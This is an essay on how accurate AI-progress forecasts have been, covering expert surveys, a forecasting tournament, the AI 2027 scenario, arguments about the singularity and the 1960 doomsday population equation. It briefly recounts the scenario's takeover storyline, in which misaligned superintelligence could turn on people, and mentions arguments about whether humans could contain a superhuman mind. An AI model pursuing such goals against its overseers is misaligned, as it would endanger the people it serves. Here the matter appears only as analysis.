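A forecaster who always says general AI is twenty years away will eventually be right. Someone who said so in 2010 was predicting 2030, which is also Metaculus's latest median for general AI. If it does arrive that year, that won't show that the forecaster's method was reliable.

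### Task milestones before and after ChatGPT

Narrow milestones are a better test because their dates come due sooner. The AI Impacts surveys asked researchers about 32 of them. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the median dates from 2016 and 2022 with what AI had done by 2023. These are some of the results:

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | AI met it in |
|---|---|---|---|
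| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Sort much longer lists than it trained on | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | Mid-2026 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers where no single answer is right | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
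| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | Mid-2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best players of *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

The 2016 respondents did well. Alexander counted six milestones that came before their median dates and six that came later or were overdue. Only the *Angry Birds* milestone fell outside their 90% confidence range.

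The 2022 respondents' forecasts were poor. ChatGPT came out about three months after their survey closed, and the judges Alexander cites ruled that it met the five milestones dated 2022 in the table. Respondents had expected these to take four to ten years. They also expected AI to master poker in 2027, but it had already done so three years before the survey.

Alexander suspects that the 2016 respondents were partly lucky. People may judge how hard a task sounds and attach a standard wait to it, such as six years for "hard but possible," whatever the year. In the six years between the surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, half the shift that a fixed wait would produce. Researchers in 2022 were also poor at judging which tasks AI would achieve first, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between their predicted order and the real one.

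His tally for 2022, nine milestones early and none late, overstates how often milestones arrive earlier than forecast. The earliest date on the 2022 list was 2024, so nothing on it could have been late by 2023. A fairer test is to count the milestones that arrived before the date by which respondents gave them a 10% chance. Eight of the 32 did, whereas well-calibrated forecasts would have produced about three. AI had already met three of the nine early milestones when the survey went out, and respondents may have assumed that the questions meant something harder. But that can't explain why the forecasts were too late for the five that ChatGPT met.

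### The tournament's resolved questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave its participants more reason to be careful. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the tournament's results, explains that participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers later merged the groups so that superforecasters and experts could debate each other and revise their forecasts. Prizes reward accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030.

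By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Four concerned AI's scores on tests, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
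| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four outcomes were closely related because better language models raised all the scores together, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than to four. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

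*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters also underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in 2021 and again in a follow-up for 2023. In the follow-up, AI experts underestimated progress by even more than the forecasters did. The experts came closer in the tournament, so neither group has been reliably more accurate.

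On the tournament's climate questions, forecasters erred in the opposite direction and expected more progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air per year by 2024, and experts expected 0.6 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. For the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The actual cost was $7.50.

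The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, and their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about new technology, though the experts in the two fields were different people.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. On average, individuals in both groups did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Even so, forecasters should have a good reason to depart from a short-range trend.

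AI also seems harder to forecast than most subjects on Metaculus. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions there, in which the site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by an average of 1.25 points. On the 56 questions about AI, the margin was 0.88 points. The AI questions may just have been more difficult.

### A 60% chance by 2040

Armstrong and Sotala separated milestones that need a lot of ordinary work from those that need a new idea. They thought people could predict the first kind fairly well. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote that mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve such a problem, because they know how unpredictable insight is.

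In 2025 the LEAP experts forecast whether AI would help solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and each carry a prize of a million dollars. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* says the question was how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them by 2027, 2030 and 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* puts the experts' median at 60% for 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

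AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, fourteen years before the deadline.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A 60% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.16, which was the median expert's score. The most confident quarter of experts scored 0.04 or less, and the least confident quarter scored at least 0.49. Answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

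For 2030, the most optimistic quarter of the experts gave a chance of at least 50%, and the least optimistic quarter gave at most 10%. If they answered in September 2025 and would have spread those chances evenly over the months to the end of 2030, someone who gave 50% would have given about an 11% chance by November 2026, and someone who gave 10% about 2%. The proof therefore came early even for many of the optimists, although a single surprise can't show that the whole panel was badly calibrated.

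Other forecasts set different conditions. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), also on Metaculus, sets no date, and its 230 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance of solving the next problem. The AI Impacts respondents also forecast when AI would be able to prove theorems as difficult as those in top mathematics journals. Their median was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey.

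LEAP's forecasts for ordinary software tasks fell behind even faster. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

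The public's forecast came true before the survey closed. The measured horizon was then 18 minutes short of the experts' forecast, with more than seven months left. By METR's November update, GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of around 40 hours. Even if its 80% horizon were a tenth of that, about four hours, it would exceed every group's median forecast for December.

### What *AI 2027* predicted

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, tells a month-by-month story, so it offers much more to check than most forecasts, which give little beyond a date. Its reputation owes a lot to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the earlier scenario reads like a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China and AI that beats people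 at the board game Diplomacy to come later than they did, which was in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that hadn't appeared. The praise comes from a colleague, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and helped write *AI 2027*.

In the new scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027, coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes human level around the middle of the year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The American government forms closer ties with the AI companies. China steals the leading American model, and the two countries race each other, cutting corners on safety. AI runs most of the economy by about 2029. If its goals are wrong, it could turn on people as early as 2030; otherwise, a small group of executives and officials ends up with most of the power.

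The story moved faster than the group's median forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for the rapid acceleration had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, and his colleagues' medians were later. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile case, meaning that the group thought there was about a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast.

One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* explained that a scenario will usually be too fast if it assumes every step takes its most likely time. A step that goes well can save only a little time, because it can't take less than zero, while a step that goes badly can take years.

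### How the authors and their critics graded it

Early in 2026 the authors judged that AI was progressing about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In August they raised this estimate to roughly 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They calculated that at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The August grade left out predictions whose dates had already passed, such as those for benchmark scores in mid-2025. The authors listed several misses. China's government had not merged the country's AI projects, and the leading companies' security was worse than in the scenario. Their biggest error was predicting that AI would become more important to the public, which had not happened on the survey measure they had chosen. The scenario was closer on the gap between the best American and Chinese models. It predicted about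 six months, and the gap was around four by one measure.

*Checking in on AI-2027* tested the scenario's earliest predictions in October 2025. The scenario's prediction for OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, was that AI would score 65% by August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% at the end of September, and another system reached 70% a few days later. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the prediction was 85% and the same Claude model scored 82%. The post called this a delay of weeks.

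Readers were less impressed. The group had published in April, so a month's delay on an August prediction was already about 25% of the forecast period. At that rate, events the scenario puts in January 2027 would happen around June. One commenter calculated that the SWE-bench score had risen a third more slowly than projected, by 2 points a month instead of 3. He also objected that the OSWorld scores came from a revised version of the test. The post's reply was that some models did better on the new version and others worse.

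Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, pointed out that the 65% grade depended heavily on benchmarks and data centers. For the speedup that AI gives to AI research, which drives the scenario's whole plot, the self-assigned grade was only 17%. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland replied in the comments that they now thought AI was helping research less in April 2025 than they had believed when they wrote the scenario. They said the speedup had since grown about as much as they expected, but from a lower start. They added that the AI companies' revenue had exceeded the scenario's forecast.

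That defense is reasonable, but it also shows how much freedom graders have when a forecast is about a quantity nobody can observe directly. The revenue figures are stronger evidence, and they support the forecast.

### Ahead of schedule by November

Three months after that August grade, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was already speeding up progress more than it had at the same point in *AI 2027*. They inferred the speedup from METR's assessment of Anthropic, and it put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Their August models had given that speedup less than a 4% chance.

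They now give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

The August grade combined many quantities, including revenue and security, while the November grade covers only one, which outsiders can't check. If the true speedup is near the bottom of METR's range, the forecast missed by much less.

One unlikely outcome doesn't prove a model wrong, since events with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25, but the forecasters themselves blamed the model. They later judged that the model they published in April 2025 had predicted progress that was too fast, and that the one they published in August 2026 had predicted progress that was too slow.

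### Do the errors lean one way?

Resolved forecasts from 2021 onward have generally underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests of language, mathematics and programming, with *AI 2027* as the main exception. They have overestimated progress on physical machines, including laundry-folding robots and carbon capture. *AI 2027* also expected governments and public opinion to change faster than they did. A plausible explanation is that AI companies can keep training models on tasks that a computer can set and mark, whereas new machines require factories and new policies require agreement.

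Part of the pattern comes from the order in which questions resolve. When forecasters predict the date of a milestone, the question resolves sooner if the milestone comes early, and it can stay open for years if the milestone comes late. The olympiad question and the Millennium Prize question both resolved because AI succeeded earlier than forecast. The tournament's three benchmark questions avoid this problem because they were about scores on a fixed date, and forecasters underestimated those scores too.

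Alexander argues against moving every AGI date earlier to correct for the forecasts' lean toward late dates. He argues that forecasters already know about the common biases and try to allow for them, and that people on each side of the debate easily see the other side's bias but overlook their own. Adjusting the published dates would also replace hundreds of considered guesses with a quick one.

His warning was reasonable in 2023, but it is less persuasive where the errors have continued. LEAP's panelists knew that earlier forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress, yet they expected the 80% time horizon to take until December to grow by an amount it almost reached in three weeks. For a milestone close to what the tests measure, such as the Automated Coder, the record is a reason to forecast an earlier date than a cautious panel does. It is a much weaker reason to do so for full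 automation of labor, which includes the kinds of physical work where people expected too much progress. Forecasts that shifted a lot in 2026 may also already include this correction.

### Do near-term successes support an AGI date?

In the most direct test of this, Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their views on long-run dangers, including AI. The correlations were all close to zero. Epoch AI similarly found no clear link between accuracy on near-term questions and whether people expected AGI early or late.

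People who disagree about AGI often expect the same things in the meantime. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a skeptic's response to the scenario, predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would not outperform most AI researchers or programmers, or substantially speed up software projects. In a reply, one of the scenario's authors agreed with most of the list as his median expectation. If both would have predicted the same benchmark scores, we can't use those scores to judge which of them is right about AGI.

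A reader of Second Thoughts made the same complaint about the scenario itself. He wrote that it combines two stories, ordinary progress until early 2027 and then an enormous leap, and that predicting the first correctly doesn't imply that the second is right. In a separate exchange, Lifland answered that useful evidence should appear before the leap, but people would have to look carefully for it.

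The speedup of AI research helps distinguish between the two sides' forecasts because they expected different amounts of it. METR's assessment counts more against the view that AI would barely speed up research by 2027 than against a forecast of a 1.5-fold speedup. Benchmark scores are more useful for ruling forecasts out than for confirming them. A stall in AI progress in 2025 would have been strong evidence against *AI 2027*, but meeting the forecast's targets a month late only means it wasn't ruled out.

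Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and very few forecasts about AGI have resolved so far. The tournament includes a forecast, due to resolve in 2030, of whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

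## Why would prediction fail once AI improves itself?

A forecaster who has predicted benchmark scores very well might still be unable to make useful predictions once AI does its own research. Some writers expect prediction to fail at the singularity threshold, when AI improves itself too fast for forecasters to keep up. The word "singularity" is also commonly used to mean that technological progress keeps speeding up, or that AI sets off a chain of ever better AI. Either could be true without making the future unpredictable.

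### Where the idea came from

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) describes the mechanism behind most later versions of this argument. It imagines an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. His dates for a thinking machine ranged from the late 1970s to the 1990s.

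Good was less confident about what would follow. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He also expected the intelligence explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way," according to extracts on organism.earth.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the failure of prediction his main point. The earliest use of "singularity" in SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry is from a short piece he wrote for *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the center of a black hole, and said that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding." The Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking, who wrote that at a black hole's singularity "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down."

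Vinge had run into the problem as a writer. He wanted to write about the first person with artificially amplified intelligence, but when he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it. Campbell's letter, quoted in LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty*, began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Ten years after the *Omni* piece, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Afterwards, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." He thought this intelligence might come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. Because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years, Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

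He also predicted that if no singularity was coming, computer hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Processor clock speeds did stall around then, but chipmakers kept adding processors that work in parallel, and the computing power behind the largest AI models kept growing quickly. Vinge's window has four years left, and some current forecasts fall inside it, including those of the AI Futures Project.

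Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* brought the word "singularity" to a much larger audience. Vinge thought the singularity would make past trends useless, but Kurzweil used past trends to predict when it would happen. He extended exponential trends in computing, gene sequencing and brain scanning, and an entry on LessWrong gives his date for the singularity as 2045.

### Three claims with one name

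Eliezer Yudkowsky, who found it "very annoying" when people mixed these ideas together, separated them in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each a modest version and a strong one:

| Claim | Modest version | Strong version | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth accelerates | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date AI fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
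| Intelligence explodes | Minds smarter than ours can make still smarter minds | Each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement, until superintelligence arrives | Good, Yudkowsky |
| The future becomes unpredictable | Smarter minds will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything that happens after they arrive | Vinge |

The modest versions of these claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Someone who extends today's hardware trend to predict the computers of 2099 assumes that progress will keep its old pace long after AI has taken over the research. Progress will be faster than that if intelligence explodes, and if Vinge is right, nobody can make such a prediction.

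People can also hold one claim without the others. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann said accelerating technology was approaching "some essential singularity," after which human life could not continue as we know it. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, with no superhuman mind involved. Thorstad (2024), a critic of the singularity hypothesis, defines the singularity as a break in history after which our fate depends largely on how we deal with artificial agents, a definition that doesn't require the future to be unpredictable.

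The philosopher David Chalmers took Good's explosion and spelled out what it depends on. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for human-level intelligence, "AI+" for intelligence greater than the smartest person's, and "AI++" for intelligence as far beyond the smartest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
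3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The premises imply that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research, stops the work.

The second premise holds only if developers can improve the method they used to build AI. This is plausible for machine learning, since they can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. It is less plausible for a computer copy of a human brain, because a more accurate copy wouldn't be any cleverer.

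The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which assumes that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and accepts that it could fail. A 10% gain in intelligence might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over infinitely many generations, these gains would compound to only about 21%. Yudkowsky's strong version has the same condition in another form. He compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out unless each fission sets off at least one more on average.

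Whether an intelligence explosion occurs therefore depends partly on the returns to research. If the argument succeeds, we can also predict that superintelligence will exist after AI crosses the threshold. Chalmers said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

### Can anyone predict a much cleverer mind?

The strong claim of unpredictability needs an argument of its own. The best-known one is roughly this:

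1. To predict exactly what a mind will do, a forecaster has to work out which action it will choose.
2. Anyone who could always do that would be at least as clever as that mind.
3. AI beyond the threshold will be much cleverer than any human forecaster.
4. So no human forecaster can predict exactly what it will do.
5. What happens in the world will depend largely on what it does.
6. So no human forecaster can predict what will happen in the world.

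The argument is fairly sound as far as step 4. It has exceptions in very simple settings such as tic-tac-toe, where anyone who has mastered the game knows how a superintelligence would play. But in anything as complicated as chess, a person who could predict every move of a much stronger player could play just as well by making the same moves.

Step 6 doesn't follow, because people can often predict a result without knowing how it will come about. *Chess and Informatics* records that the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in 1997. Its programmers could not have chosen its moves themselves, but they knew it would try to win and had reason to think it would be good at it.

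Yudkowsky gives an example in *Belief in Intelligence*. A friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict whether she will turn left or right at any junction, but you can be confident that you will reach the airport. If she lived in another part of the city, she would take a completely different route, and your prediction would be the same.

A thought experiment in LessWrong's article supports this. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, a weak player writes down how likely she thinks each legal move is. If there are 20 legal moves and she has no idea which it will choose, she gives each one 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random according to her percentages. On any given turn, she assigns the same probabilities to both programs' moves. But she should expect to lose to Deep Blue, while RandomBlue will lose pieces needlessly. When Deep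 Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, it has probably found something she missed, whereas RandomBlue has probably blundered.

She must therefore know the result from something other than the moves. In the airport example, the passenger has to know that the driver wants her to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. AI beyond the threshold would be a capable planner by definition, and it could presumably learn what it needed to know about the world. It is harder to be sure of its goals. Deep Blue's programmers gave it the goal of winning, but a forecaster who doesn't know an AI system's goals can't use its skill to predict the outcome.

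The chess answer is also limited because chess has fixed rules. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do in the game, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Nobody has a complete list of the actions available in the real world, so a forecaster might correctly predict that an AI system will achieve its goal and still have no idea what else will happen along the way.

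Predicting the winner is also easier when one player is far stronger. Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue was close, and a sensible forecaster could easily have picked Kasparov. If several companies or countries have AI of about the same ability, knowing that the strongest will usually win doesn't tell us which of them will win.

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind while arguing that people couldn't keep such a mind confined. A "weakly superhuman" mind thinks like a person but much faster, while a "strongly superhuman" mind is different in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might never arrive at a single human insight. The argument from cleverness applies mainly to strong superhumanity. If AI mostly does what human researchers would have done, only sooner, a forecaster could start with what people already expect of the next fifty years and assume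 it will happen earlier. That would give her a basis for a forecast, though she might get the timing badly wrong.

Campbell's letter was probably right about fiction, because a novelist who writes about a superhuman mind has to come up with what it would invent and say. A forecaster can often answer a less detailed question, such as whether the economy will grow faster.

### Do old trends survive new researchers?

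Another argument for unpredictability doesn't depend on how clever AI is, only on who is doing the research:

1. Past trends in AI came from human researchers using a growing supply of hardware.
2. Beyond the threshold, AI will do the research, so the amount and quality of research will depend on how good AI already is.
3. A trend that people measured under the old arrangement tells us nothing about the new one.
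4. So past trends can't help anyone forecast progress beyond the threshold.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. A doubling time summarizes past growth, and the causes of that growth can change. METR's time horizons began growing faster in 2024, probably because of a new training method, while people were still doing nearly all the research. If a new training method can change the trend, replacing the researchers with AI surely can too.

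The third premise is too strong, because AI takes over the work gradually. METR estimates that AI was already contributing substantially to the pace of Anthropic's progress in the fall of 2026. Forecasters can watch how progress responds as AI does more of the work, rather than relying only on earlier figures. The old trend is still useful as a baseline. If AI adds to human research without replacing anything useful, progress should be faster than it would have been otherwise, though ideas may become harder to find.

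The argument does show that forecasters shouldn't simply extend the old trend. They need a model of the feedback between AI and research, which the AI Futures Model is meant to provide. But a model with the right mechanism and badly chosen settings can be as misleading as a trend that no longer applies. The AI Futures Model's developers soon judged the forecasts from their August 2026 version too slow.

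### How a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date

Feedback of this kind can produce growth that is quite different from ordinary exponential growth. Let x be something that helps to produce more of itself, such as the ability to do AI research. A simple model is

dx/dt = a · x^(1+e)

The left side is how fast x is growing, a is a constant, and e is the strength of the extra feedback. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate relative to x, which is a · x^e. If e is zero, this rate stays at a, and x grows exponentially, becoming very large but remaining finite on every date. The rate falls as x grows if e is below zero, and rises if e is above zero.

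To see where this leads, let x₀ be the starting value and g = a · x₀^e the growth rate at the start. Solving the equation for e above zero gives

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − e · g · t)^(1/e)

The denominator shrinks over time and reaches zero when t = 1 / (e · g), at which point x is infinite. A quantity that initially grows at 10% a year becomes infinite after 10 years if e is 1, 100 years if e is 0.1, and 1,000 years if e is 0.01.

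The date is therefore very sensitive to e, and e is hard to measure. After ten years, a quantity has grown 2.72-fold if e = 0 and 2.87-fold if e = 0.1. A forecaster with noisy data could hardly tell the two cases apart, though only the second ever becomes infinite, which it does within a century.

The same idea is easier to follow in doublings. In this model, each doubling takes 2^(−e) times as long as the one before, so an e of about 0.15 gives the 10% shortening in the earlier example of time horizons. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, all the doublings together take

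4 + 4r + 4r² + … = 4 / (1 − r) months

as long as r is below 1:

| Each doubling takes | First 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | First 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 of the one before | 18 months | 19.8 months | 20 months |
| 0.9 of the one before | 26 months | 35 months | 40 months |
| The same time | 40 months | 80 months | No limit |
| 1.1 times the one before | 64 months | 19 years | No limit |

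The rows are hard to tell apart at first. After three doublings, the 0.9 path is only about five weeks ahead of the steady one.

If x is something physical, such as computing power, it has to stop following the 0.9 path long before month 40. On that path, the 47th doubling takes less than a day and the 77th less than an hour, by which time x is more than 10²³ times its starting value.

Chalmers describes a more extreme version, the "speed explosion." Suppose computers double in speed with every two years of design work, and human-level AI takes over that work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Hutter (2012), in *Can intelligence explode*, also treats this separately from an intelligence explosion, since designers who think faster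 aren't necessarily smarter. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but argues that speed could still go far beyond the human level because our brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits.

### The population forecast for November 13, 2026

People have already tested one forecast of this kind up to its date. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in November 1960, the University of Illinois physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Mora and Amiot calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026, if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

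Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly, then begin to compete for food, and their numbers level off in an S-shaped curve. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people might be different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population could organize itself better against nature and keep more of its members alive, so its growth rate might rise with its size, which corresponds to e greater than zero in the equation above.

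They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best value of e was almost exactly 1, and the formula was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula typically missed the historical estimates by about 7%. Because e is so close to 1, each doubling takes roughly half of the time remaining, as in the speed explosion. From 1960, the next doubling would take 33 years, the one after that about 17, and then about eight.

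The predicted date, 2026.87, had a stated error of 5.5 years either way, which gives a range from mid-2021 to mid-2032. The decimal falls in mid-November, but a hundredth of a year is nearly four days, so the calculation couldn't pick out a single day. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek that the choice of November 13 was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

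Some readers took the date literally. Two weeks later, Science News published *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian MacEachern (2026) describes the paper as something of a sensation that newspapers and magazines discussed around the world.

For three decades the formula did rather well. Here it is alongside rounded United Nations estimates, with both figures for the middle of the year:

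| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 11.2 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

If anything, the formula's predictions were too low at first. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that the world's population was still above the predicted level in 1994, halfway between the formula's publication and its doomsday date. When that date arrived, the population was a little over 8 billion.

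The formula failed because people had fewer children. Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just after the paper came out, and that the birth rate has since fallen by about half. The formula could not account for this because its growth rate depended only on the number of people.

Someone who followed birth rates could have seen the formula's failure coming twenty years before it appeared in the population totals in the 1990s. By 1990 the formula required the population to be growing by 2.7% a year, but the real rate had peaked at about 2% and was falling. The total was still close to the forecast because the population had been ahead in 1960 and had at first grown faster than the formula required. The formula's close fit to the past, even over two thousand years, didn't show that the cause of the growth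 was still operating.

Von Foerster probably wouldn't have been surprised. The paper's forecast applied only if past growth continued, and its last part proposed preventing this with a "peoplo-stat," a control mechanism that would hold families to a little over two children on average. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that the paper was tongue-in-cheek. He says von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to use a fixed model for a system that can adapt, and to encourage people to do something about population growth.

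### What an infinite value can tell a forecaster

If a model predicts an infinite value on some date, it must stop working before then. We can estimate that the population formula would have failed by late 2022 at the latest, when it required growth of about 25% a year. Women of childbearing age make up roughly a quarter of the population, so each of them would have had to give birth every year, with nobody dying. The formula actually failed some thirty years before that biological limit, because of choices people made. Nobody could have worked out from the equation when it would fail or why.

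The curve also doesn't show how large x will get before something stops it. By the date when the world's population was supposed to become infinite, it had grown less than threefold since 1960. In another case, x might grow a million-fold before anything stopped it, and that growth would matter far more to people living through it than whether x ever reached infinity.

What it means for a curve to reach infinity also depends on the quantity being measured. Kokotajlo argued that a time horizon, unlike a population, could be infinite. A curve that reaches an infinite time horizon in 2029 could therefore be right without implying that research, wealth or intelligence would become infinite.

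An infinite value in an equation is not evidence that the future is unpredictable. Von Foerster's formula gives a definite population for every day until its final moment, and has no solution after that. This is a limitation of the equation, since most of the world in December 2026 was quite easy to foresee in October.

The failed forecast is still relevant to AI because the earlier growth may have come from a feedback loop, in which more people have more ideas and the resulting technology supports more people. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that slowing population growth broke this loop and "cancelled" the singularity, because a richer world no longer produced proportionately more researchers. AI could restart the loop by letting companies turn money directly into research labor. The effect would depend on whether hardware, experiments and the rest of the economy could keep up.

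## What can still be forecast beyond the threshold?

Some forecasters have put numbers on the world after AGI anyway. These are the answers Metaculus users had given by late October 2026. All but the top row concern the situation five years after AGI:

| Question | Median | Middle half of the probability | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months from weakly general AI to superintelligence | 28 | 8 to 117 | 357 |
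| World economic growth per year | 7.4% | 3.4% to 11.6% | 35 |
| Share of Americans with a job | 39.7% | 17.7% to 55.6% | 28 |
| Number of biological humans | 8.8 billion | 8.4 to 9.3 billion | 41 |
| Chance that humans are extinct | 1% | – | 168 |

The 28-month wait seems to clash with the site's dates for AGI. The median date for weakly general AI is September 2027, and 28 months after that is January 2030. Superintelligence would then apparently arrive ten months before the median date for general AI, which requires a system that can assemble a model Ferrari.

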